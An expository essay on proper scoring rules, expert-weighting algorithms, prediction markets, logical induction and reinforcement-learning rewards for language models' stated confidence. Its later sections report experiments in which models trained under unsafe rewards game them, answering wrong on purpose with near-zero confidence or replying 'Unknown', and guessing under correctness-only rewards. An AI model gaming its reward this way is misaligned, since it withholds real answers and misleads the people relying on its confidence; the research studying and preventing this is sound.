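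Eliminating every hypothesis that makes a wrong prediction fails when observations are noisy. If 1% of observations are wrong, the true hypothesis has a 37% chance of surviving 100 observations and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Once eliminated, it cannot return, and often all the other hypotheses are eliminated too. A learner with graded weights can allow for errors by having each hypothesis assign probability 0.99 to the outcome it predicts and 0.01 to the opposite. A wrong observation then divides the true hypothesis's weight by 99 relative to a rival that predicted that observation. The true hypothesis regains this loss the next time it is right and that rival is wrong.

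Elimination also can't distinguish between hypotheses that assign probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. No sequence of coin tosses contradicts a hypothesis that gives heads a probability of 0.8 or one that gives it 0.5, so a learner that only eliminates hypotheses would never favor either one.

A hypothesis can gain a high weight by predicting better than its rivals without being true, and often no hypothesis on the list is exactly true. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the learner considers only two chances of heads, 0.8 and 0.5. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the odds are about 224 to 1 in favour of 0.8. Weight moves to the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true chances. The divergence is 0.028 per toss for 0.8 and 0.082 for 0.5. Favouring 0.8 is sensible given these two options, but the learner is now more than 99% sure of something false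 and will keep forecasting 80%.

### Regret

The guarantee about $\ln K$ did not require any hypothesis to be true. Computer scientists have built a theory on this kind of comparison, usually with "experts" in place of hypotheses. An expert can be a person, a program or a formula. They count losses, which are scores with the sign reversed, and they judge the learner by its regret, its total loss minus that of the single expert who turned out best:

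$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the learner's loss in round $t$, $\ell_{i,t}$ is expert $i$'s loss, and the expectation is over any random choices the learner makes. A learner has "no regret" if $R/T$ goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, even when an adversary picks the outcomes. This standard is relative to the experts, so a learner with no regret can still predict badly if all the experts do.

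The usual method is multiplicative weights. After each round, the learner multiplies expert $i$'s weight by $1-\eta\,\ell_{i,t}$, where the step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. A close relative called Hedge multiplies by $e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}}$ instead. If the loss is minus the log score and $\eta = 1$, that factor is the probability the expert gave to what happened, so Hedge is Bayes' rule. For other losses between 0 and 1, a smaller step keeps a few bad rounds from wiping out a good expert's weight, and the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T \ln K}$. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Kivinen and Warmuth reduced this bound to order $\ln K$ for squared error by averaging the experts' forecasts and tuning the step size.

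### Experts who want influence

All this takes the experts' reports as given. But human experts may care about their weight, since it is a public measure of their credibility. The website FiveThirtyEight, for example, combined election polls and also published ratings of the pollsters. In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) study what happens when each expert reports whatever maximises her expected weight after the round.

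If the learner multiplies an expert's weight by $f(p, x)$ when she reports $p$ and the outcome is $x$, she faces the same problem as the forecaster in the last section, with $f$ as the payment. So the update rule encourages honesty if and only if $f$ is a proper scoring rule. The standard update with the absolute loss $|p-x|$ is not proper. That loss is 1 minus the probability she gave to what happened, so the update is a form of the linear score, and she reports 1 if her belief is above one half and 0 if it is below. This misreporting can increase the learner's loss. When experts are honest, a learner that always predicts the outcome with more weight behind it has a total loss of at most about twice that of the best expert. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that if the experts are selfish, it can lose four times as much as the best expert would have lost by reporting her beliefs.

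With squared loss, the standard update already rewards experts for reporting honestly, because its factor $1-\eta(p-x)^2$ is a rescaled and shifted Brier score. This holds even if experts collude and share their gains. If the learner's own loss is also squared, the usual guarantees apply to the experts' true beliefs.

A learner that cares about absolute loss can also update by a proper score, but it still does worse than it could with honest experts. The spherical score lowers its worst-case loss from 4 times the best expert's loss to $2+\sqrt2$ times, about 3.41. Randomising between the outcomes and updating by the Brier score lowers the factor to 2.62. A randomising learner could reach a factor of 1 with honest experts, but Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under mild technical conditions, no update rule of this type, proper or not, can do so with selfish experts.

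Part of the difficulty is that the update that keeps experts honest uses squared loss, while the learner is judged on absolute loss. An expert who always says 50% has an absolute loss of 0.5 per round and a squared loss of 0.25. One who is always certain, and right 60% of the time, loses 0.4 on either measure. The update therefore favours the first expert, although the learner would do better to follow the second. These are worst cases, though. In a simulation with ten experts, the rules that keep experts honest came within 0.3% of the best expert's loss after 200,000 rounds, while the standard absolute-loss rule was still 14% above it.

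Freeman and colleagues object that reputation is relative. Doubling every expert's weight gives nobody more influence, so an expert should care about her share of the total. Proper losses then no longer guarantee honest reports. In their example, one expert believes an event is 50% likely and all the others report 0. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so any weight she keeps is a larger share of the total. She therefore cares more about scoring well when it happens, and reports a probability above 50%. With three experts and a step size of 1/3, her best report is about 52.5%, though it raises her expected share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point over reporting 50%.

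Their remedy is to make each expert bet a fraction $\eta$ of her current share $\pi_{i,t}$ against the others:

$$\pi_{i,t+1} = \pi_{i,t}\Big(1 - \eta\,\big(\ell_{i,t} - \textstyle\sum_j \pi_{j,t}\,\ell_{j,t}\big)\Big)$$

The shares still sum to 1 without any rescaling, and each expert's next share is a linear function of her own loss, so with a proper loss she does best by reporting her true beliefs. The regret is at most $2\sqrt{T \ln K}$, which for ten experts and 10,000 rounds is about 303, or 0.03 per round. For squared loss, this guarantee is much weaker than Kivinen and Warmuth's, which is of order $\ln K$ and does not grow with the number of rounds. The proof also covers only experts who look one round ahead. For experts who plan further, Freeman and colleagues offer a different algorithm, whose regret diminishes in their simulations, but they do not prove that it does so in general.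 In *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, Sadeghi and Fazel (2023) extend the problem to a learner that picks several experts each round, and find that treating every possible group as one expert is neither efficient nor effective.

### Paying for improvements

Prediction markets pay in money, and they too can reward people for moving a shared forecast. In the market scoring rule that Robin Hanson introduced in 2003, there is one public forecast at any time, and anyone may replace it. A trader who replaces $p'$ with $p$ receives

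$$S(p, x) - S(p', x)$$

once the outcome $x$ is known, where $S$ is a proper score. She cannot change the second term, so if this is her only trade, she does best to report her belief.

Suppose a market that uses the log score starts at 50% for rain. Alice moves it to 70%, and Bob then moves it to 90%. If it rains, Alice receives $\ln(0.7/0.5)$, or 0.34, and Bob receives $\ln(0.9/0.7)$, or 0.25. If it stays dry, Alice pays 0.51 and Bob pays 1.10. Each trader receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the previous one, so the intermediate scores cancel and the organiser pays only the final score minus the initial one. Here that total is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69, however many people trade.

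A trader who expects to trade again may do better by waiting. In *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, Ban (2018) gives an example in which the public wants to know a number $x$. Each signal is equally likely to be $x+\epsilon$ or $x-\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ unknown, so it takes two different signals to find $x$, which is their average. An expert receives a private signal on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, the expert receives another on Tuesday, and the answer comes out on Wednesday.

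If the expert reports truthfully on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that the public can work out $x$ on Monday, and only a 25% chance that she will be the one to announce it on Tuesday. If she keeps quiet, her chance of announcing it on Tuesday rises to 75%, since she fails only when all three signals are the same. The log score for a continuous quantity rewards an exact answer so much more than a vague one that her expected score is higher if she keeps quiet, and the public gets the information two days late.

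Whether a trader gains by delaying her report depends on how her information relates to the other traders'. If two signals are worth more together than separately, as in this example, she wants to be the one who combines them. If they overlap, she wants to report before someone else does. Under the log score, traders whose signals are independent given the outcome do best to report everything immediately. For normally distributed signals, Ban finds that immediate reporting is also best under the log score whenever the correlation between them is low, but that under the Brier score a trader with two chances to report never does best by being truthful the first time. His remedy is to discount each forecast's score according to when the trader made it, so that she loses by waiting. This restores prompt, truthful reporting in these cases unless the signals are perfectly correlated given the outcome,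 as they are in the Sunday example.

### Logical induction

Markets can also help with a problem that Bayes' rule leaves open. The laws of probability require that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) consider someone who is unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Nobody can meet that standard without the time to compute the digit, so Garrabrant and colleagues want one that is achievable with limited computing power.

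"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. On day $n$ the reasoner sets a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 dollars for each sentence $\phi$ of a formal language, and must buy and sell at that price. A share of $\phi$ is worth 1 dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction produces a growing list $D_n$ of proven sentences. A trader is a program that takes the day's number as input and outputs a rule for what to buy and sell, given all the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$.

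To value a trader's holdings before everything is settled, consider every assignment of true and false to the sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with $D_n$. Garrabrant and colleagues call such an assignment $\mathbb{W}$ a world. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\big(\textstyle\sum_{i \le n} T_i\big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ consistent with } D_n \,\Big\}$$

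has a lower bound but no upper bound, where $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$. In other words, its possible losses stay within some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears on day $t$, it risks at most 50 cents a day. From then on it gains 50 cents a day. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

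Garrabrant and colleagues ensure that such prices exist, even though traders react to them, by requiring trades to vary continuously with the prices. Without this requirement, consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells otherwise would profit at any price. Continuity prevents this because a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

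The construction uses this fact and has three parts. A market maker takes a single trader's rule for day $n$ and searches for prices at which the trade gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world, so the trader gains less than one dollar over all days. A budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that it can never lose more than $b$ dollars. A trading firm combines all efficiently computable traders into one. It gives trader $k$ with budget $b$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$ and includes only the first $n$ traders on day $n$. Each day the market maker sets prices with the firm as its single trader.

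Since all the budgets, so weighted, add up to at most $2, the firm's worth is at least

$$2^{-k-b} \times (\text{gain of trader } k \text{ with budget } b) - 2$$

The firm would make unlimited gains if any trader did, but it can never gain as much as $1, so no trader can make unlimited gains. The same inequality caps each trader's gains at $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ dollars. The weights $2^{-k-b}$ work much like a prior over strategies.

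Many properties follow from the criterion, and each is proved by describing a trader that would profit if the property failed. Prices converge, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, they obey the laws of probability. If an efficient program generates a series of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches $1, even if its proof takes vastly longer than $n$ days to find. If no efficient method can predict certain distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" on the day the question first comes up approaches 10 cents. Prices are also calibrated, in that the fraction of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents tends to 80%, if that fraction converges.

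All of these statements describe what happens eventually. A reasoner could price every sentence at 50 cents for the first million days and still be a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a limited amount from a million days of bad prices. The ceiling on gains is also too high to be much help. For the thirtieth trader in the list with a budget of $1, it is about $6.4 billion. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory provides no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The Bayesian learner's bound of $\ln K$ holds after any number of observations, but that learner has a finite list of hypotheses and can compute what each of them predicts.

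### Hypotheses that promise rewards

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't make choices, and using its prices to choose is difficult because an agent sees the reward only for the option it takes. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) needs only the rewards the agent receives. In each round $t$, the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one, states an estimate $e_t$ of its reward, and gets a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward $h_t$ for taking it.

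Their criterion has two conditions. The agent must not overestimate in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

It must also have grounds for ignoring a hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. Each round in which $h_t > e_t$ counts as a rejection. If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, there must be a set $M$ of test rounds in which it took the recommended option, and the hypothesis's record on them,

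$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

must go to minus infinity along the rounds of rejection. A hypothesis that keeps its promises can therefore be rejected only finitely often.

In the main example, one option gives a reward equal to the $2^t$-th binary digit of π, and the other gives a known reward $x_t$. The hypothesis "take $x_t$ and expect $x_t$" always predicts its reward exactly, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and predicts a reward slightly below 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis give an average reward of 1/2, so the estimates must also approach at least 1/2. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must receive the larger of the two on average. It therefore takes the digit when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and the known amount when $x_t$ is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing fraction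 of rounds.

The agent can satisfy both conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the smaller of its promise and its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate. The winning hypothesis pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of wealth. To give every hypothesis further chances, the agent hands out a small allowance, for instance $1/(n\,i^2)$ to hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited total, but the amount handed out per round shrinks to zero. Since no bidder's wealth goes below zero, the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance.

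This criterion differs from minimising regret, as Oesterheld and colleagues show with an example. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the sure option in this situation, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that doesn't randomise always has a regret of 1/2 per round, because the option it passed over would have paid that much more. But whenever it takes the second option, it gets nothing. The hypothesis "take the sure option and expect 1/2" always predicts the reward correctly, so an agent that meets the criterion learns to keep taking the sure option. More generally, if an efficient method can identify an option worth at least $L_t$ in each round, the agent's average reward will in the limit be at least the average of $L_t$.

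The agent must also use more computing power than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise, one of them could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would then reject that hypothesis every time and never test it.

The two conditions take effect at very different speeds. With the example allowance, the average overestimate is at most about 0.012 after 1,000 rounds. But the hundredth hypothesis receives a total of only about $\ln T / 10{,}000$ in $T$ rounds. If a rival reliably earns 0.4 and always bids 0.4, the hundredth hypothesis needs a wealth of 0.4 before the agent tests it even once, which takes about $e^{4000}$ rounds, a number with more than 1,700 digits. A designer could give it more money sooner, but some hypothesis will always have to wait that long, because there are infinitely many to cover and the allowance per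 round must shrink towards zero.

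## A language model rewarded for its answer and its stated confidence

In the auction that Oesterheld and colleagues describe, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. Similarly, a language model can respond to a question with an answer and the probability that the answer is right. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), almost all successful reinforcement learning of models that reason before they answer has used a reward that depends only on the answer.

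### Rewarding correctness alone

Suppose the model receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then has an expected reward of $p$. Admitting ignorance earns 0, the same as being wrong, so the model does better by guessing, even if the guess has only a 2% chance of being correct. Its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so it earns the same whether it claims to be certain of every answer or of none.

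Damani and colleagues used this kind of training on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, with questions from HotpotQA, whose answers combine facts from two paragraphs. The trained model answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly. To measure its calibration, they sorted its answers into ten bins by stated confidence and found the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the expected calibration error, which was 0.37. The model's error rate and the mean squared error of its confidence were also 0.37. The three figures would be equal if the model claimed certainty every time.

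Before training, the calibration error was even larger, at 0.53, but the model was right only 39.7% of the time. The effect of the reward is easier to see on six sets of questions unlike the training data, because accuracy on them hardly changed. Training for correctness raised the calibration error on these sets from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Charging for errors

One way to discourage guessing is to make a wrong answer cost more than silence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, restate a scheme of this kind that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. It works like a quiz with a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. The expected reward for answering is

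$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. With a threshold of 50%, an error costs 1; at 75% it costs 3, and at 90% it costs 9. A multiple-choice exam with five options that deducts a quarter of a mark for each error has a threshold of 20%, so a blind guess breaks even. Rewarding correctness alone amounts to a threshold of zero.

In such a quiz, the model reveals only whether its confidence is above the threshold. Different users need different thresholds, as with the people deciding whether to carry umbrellas. The model could instead state a confidence $c$ once and let it stand as an answer in every quiz with a threshold below $c$ and as an abstention in the rest. If thresholds occur with weights $w(t)$, the total rewards for a right and a wrong answer are

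$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Tan and colleagues prove that if the weights on the thresholds are non-negative and have a finite total below each stated confidence $c$, reporting honest confidence maximizes expected reward, and an answer more likely to be right never has a lower expected reward. If every threshold is equally common, a right answer earns $c$ and a wrong one earns $c + \ln(1-c)$, which is negative. If low thresholds are more common, with $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, a right answer earns $2c - c^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. Damani and colleagues had already derived this second pair of rewards in a different way.

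### Correctness plus a Brier score

They call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence $c$, and receives

$$R = a - (c - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness and the second is the Brier score of the stated confidence. For any given answer, $c$ appears only in the Brier score, so the model does best to state its true chance $p$ of being right. The expected reward is then

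$$p - p(1-p)^2 - (1-p)\,p^2 = p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.25 on average, and one with a 90% chance earns 0.81. This average reward, $p^2$, rises with $p$, so the model cannot raise it by giving an answer that is less likely to be right.

The Brier score alone does not have this property. An honest model expects a score of $-p(1-p)$, which is as high at $p = 0$ as at $p = 1$. A model that cannot find the right answer can therefore write nonsense, state a confidence of zero and receive a perfect score. A proper score encourages honesty about an event that the forecaster cannot influence, but here the model chooses the answer whose correctness it is forecasting.

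Adding 1 for a correct answer removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose under the Brier score, but not under the log score. Under the log score, a model that gives an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, and honestly states 50% confidence, earns $0.5 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$ on average. It earns more, almost 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating confidence near 0.

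To test RLCR, Damani and colleagues changed HotpotQA so that the evidence was often incomplete. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. The researchers removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, each for a third of the questions, and removed enough irrelevant ones to leave eight paragraphs. The model trained on 20,000 of these questions, and for each it wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence. The table compares it with the untrained model, the model trained only for correctness, and that correctness-trained model paired with a second language model trained to predict which of its answers were right. "Ranking" is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

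| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

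RLCR reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the unfamiliar tasks, which include trivia, school mathematics and graduate-level science, it was better calibrated than any of the alternatives. Its calibration error on those tasks was still large, at 0.21, which means that stated confidence and actual accuracy differed by 21 percentage points on average.

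Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than from the instruction to analyse uncertainty. Damani and colleagues gave the same instruction to the model trained for correctness alone, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The analysis therefore helps too, but with it the model writes more than twice as much text.

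The results on mathematics are less one-sided. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR matched correctness-only training in accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The second model also reached 0.10 and was better than RLCR at ranking right answers above wrong ones (0.78 against 0.67). Damani and colleagues also showed the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

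A model can be well calibrated on single answers and still give inconsistent confidences across different answers to the same question. Damani and colleagues drew several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. At most one of these answers could be right, so the total should not exceed 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar tasks. The reward scores one answer at a time, so it does not directly penalise a model for being 70% sure of each of two contradictory answers on different attempts.

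### When a model gains by answering wrongly

Tan and colleagues found the general condition for a reward that a model cannot game in this way. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. An honest model whose best answer has a chance $p$ of being right expects

$$V(p) = p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p)$$

The derivative of this is $f(p) - g(p)$ plus $p\,f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p)$. The second part is zero, because it is the slope of the expected reward with respect to stated confidence, and that reward peaks at the honest report. Therefore

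$$V'(p) = f(p) - g(p)$$

A better answer has a higher expected reward wherever a right answer earns more than a wrong one given with the same confidence. In a sensible scheme, $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, so $f - g$ is smallest when confidence is near zero. A scheme is safe in the weak sense, meaning that a better answer never has a lower expected reward, if three conditions hold: the ratios $f'(c)/(c-1)$ and $g'(c)/c$ are equal, which honesty requires; their common value is never positive; and $f$ is at least as large as $g$ as confidence approaches zero.

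If the Brier term has a weight of $k$, a right answer at zero confidence earns $1-k$ and a wrong one earns 0, so the scheme is safe only if $k$ is at most 1. RLCR uses a weight of 1, the largest safe value. With a weight of 2, the expected reward is $2p^2 - p$, which is negative for every answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. With the log score, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no positive weight is safe over the whole range of confidence. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under four schemes. Under each, a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero earns about 0.

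| Chance that the best answer is right | Correctness only | Plus Brier | Plus 2 × Brier | Plus log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Under the log scheme, the model gets a higher expected reward by answering wrong on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. A designer can still use the log score by giving it a small weight and setting a floor on confidence. Tan and colleagues set the floor at 1/202, and a weight of $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, is then small enough to remove the incentive to answer wrong on purpose.

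They then trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a smaller model from the same family, under each scheme. The next table gives its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random and on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems. Each cell lists accuracy on the easy, medium and hard questions, in that order.

| Reward | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed (%) | DeepMath-103K (%) |
|---|---|---|
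| Correctness only | 62.7, 42.5, 21.0 | 53.1, 39.4, 41.9 |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2, 41.8, 20.3 | 51.1, 38.0, 39.8 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0, 23.2, 9.6 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Correctness + log | 20.2, 6.2, 2.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 62.7, 42.0, 20.9 | 53.3, 40.6, 42.6 |
| Brier only | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| All thresholds equally common | 61.1, 40.0, 19.2 | 33.1, 22.6, 29.2 |

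On HotpotQA, doubling the weight of the Brier term reduced the model's correct answers by 16% on easy questions and 53% on hard ones, as one would expect if the model stopped attempting questions it was unlikely to get right. On DeepMath, models trained under the unsafe schemes sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 by the end of training. A designer who tracked only calibration error might mistake this for success, because a confidence of 0 is accurate for an answer that is always wrong.

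The theory identifies the incentive but does not predict how far a model will follow it. On a third set, BigMath, doubling the Brier weight from 1 to 2 made almost no difference. Accuracy on the hard problems went from 31.2% to 31.9%, even though most of those answers must have had less than a 50% chance of being correct. Tan and colleagues do not settle when gaming occurs. One explanation that fits their results is that a model gives up selectively only if it can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong, for instance because a paragraph is visibly missing. Otherwise it must either try every question or give up on all of them. On DeepMath the model's accuracy is close to or below 50% at every level of difficulty, so giving up on everything would lose little reward and might gain some. On BigMath it gets 95% of the easy problems and 75% of the medium ones right, so giving up on everything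 would lose much more.

A scheme can remove the incentive to be wrong and still produce a less accurate model than rewarding correctness alone. The scheme in which all thresholds are equally common satisfies the conditions, but its accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was only 33%, against 53% with correctness alone. Tan and colleagues say that the safe schemes mostly match correctness-only training, and this result is the clearest exception. Of the safe schemes, this one penalizes confident errors most harshly, which may have made training difficult.

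### How the learning algorithm can change the incentive

These derivations all show which report maximises the expected reward. A learning algorithm adjusts a model in steps, which do not always lead to that report. In one case, this makes an improper reward work like a proper one.

Consider a model that assigns probabilities $p_i$ to a fixed list of options, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and receives 1 if it was right and 0 if not, minus the probability it had given that option. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, derive the effect of this reward and credit the observation to the author of an open-source program. The standard algorithm, called REINFORCE, changes the model's parameters in the direction that makes the chosen option more probable, in proportion to the reward. Write $x_i$ for 1 if option $i$ is right and 0 otherwise. Choosing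 option $i$ moves the parameters in proportion to $(x_i - p_i)\,\nabla \ln p_i$, and this happens with probability $p_i$. Since $p_i$ times $\nabla \ln p_i$ is just $\nabla p_i$, the average step is

$$\sum_i (x_i - p_i)\,\nabla p_i = -\tfrac12\,\nabla \sum_i (x_i - p_i)^2$$

The right-hand side is half the gradient of the Brier score, so the algorithm improves the Brier score on average without anyone computing it.

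For example, suppose option A is right in 70% of similar cases and option B in 30%. If the model assigns them probabilities of 70% and 30%, the average reward for each option and the average step are both zero. If the model were rewarded only for correctness, the average reward would be 0.7 for choosing A and 0.3 for choosing B, so the algorithm would keep raising the probability of A until it reached 100%.

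Yet an agent that set out to maximise this reward would not report 70%. Its expected reward from giving A a probability $p$ is

$$0.7\,p + 0.3\,(1-p) - p^2 - (1-p)^2$$

which is highest at $p = 0.6$. REINFORCE leads to 70% instead, because it treats the reward as a fixed number and ignores the fact that changing $p$ also changes the amount subtracted. Turner's distinction between what a reward-maximising agent would do and what training produces thus has a consequence that one can calculate.

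Antunes and colleagues do not use the method. When the right option is known, a designer can train the probabilities directly on a proper score and reach the same optimum without the noise of random choices. Reinforcement learning is useful when feedback is available only for the chosen option. For example, an office that sends a court letter to the wrong department learns that the choice was wrong, but not which department was right. A written confidence such as "80%" also calls for reinforcement learning, because the model writes it through a series of random word choices.

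But direct training does not guarantee calibration on new questions. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a model on the sum of the log and Brier scores. The model passes its input through the same layers up to eight times and can give probabilities after each pass. Its calibration error on test questions was 0.082 after three passes and 0.093 after eight, because its confidence kept rising after most of its answers had stopped changing.

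A common step in reinforcement learning can also distort the incentive a proper score gives for stating confidence honestly. Most of the experiments in this section use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it. Like the training that Sin and colleagues use, GRPO subtracts the average reward for a group of responses from each response's reward. In its original form, it then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends earlier work on yes-or-no questions and proves that subtracting the average preserves the incentive, while dividing by the standard deviation generally distorts it.

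Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model forecasts 85% half the time and 95% the other half. Both forecasts are off by five percentage points, and their Brier scores are equal on average. The 95% forecast scores 0.02 more than the other if the event happens and 0.18 less if it doesn't, but the event is nine times as likely to happen as not. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores makes the two differences the same size. The 95% forecast then gets the higher reward nine times out of ten, by the same margin as it gets the lower reward the other time, so training pushes the forecasts up. In large groups, the algorithm behaves as if each outcome's probability were $q_k/\sigma_k$, rescaled to sum to 1, where $q_k$ is its true probability and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the scores when it occurs. Here the target becomes about 99% instead of 90%.

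Ye and colleagues trained models with and without the division, under both the Brier and the log score. The division made both scores worse and the forecasts too extreme, but had no significant effect on accuracy, meaning how often the outcome the model rated most probable happened. Tan and colleagues also leave the division out.

### Training on forecasts of real events

News events provide many forecasting questions whose answers are uncertain now but become known later. These questions are also harder to game. A model that chooses its own answer can pick one that is sure to be wrong, but a model asked whether a ceasefire will be signed by March cannot change the event. A Brier or log score can then safely be used on its own.

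In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five strictly proper scores as rewards. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from news between July 2024 and January 2026. For each question, the model read summaries of articles published before a cutoff date and gave a probability. The reward depended on what happened later. Two of the scores come from a family that lets the designer choose which probabilities matter most. The table shows results on 965 other questions.

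| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | −0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | −0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Weighted towards low probabilities | −0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Weighted towards 50% | −0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Every reward improved all three measures. About 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would get a Brier score of −0.204. Training with the Brier score roughly doubled the model's lead over that forecaster, from 0.018 to 0.039. Calibration improved much more than ranking, except under the score weighted towards 50%. That score penalises errors in low probabilities only lightly, and low probabilities are common when most events don't happen.

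The differences among the other four rewards are small, and the main comparison used only one trained model for each reward. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random starting points, the differences in overall performance varied with the starting point. Three of the five authors work for the company whose proprietary software produced the questions. The improvement over the untrained model is better supported, but a simpler method might achieve much of it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for comparing proper-score training with a separate program that corrects a model's probabilities afterwards, using the same data, model and computing budget.

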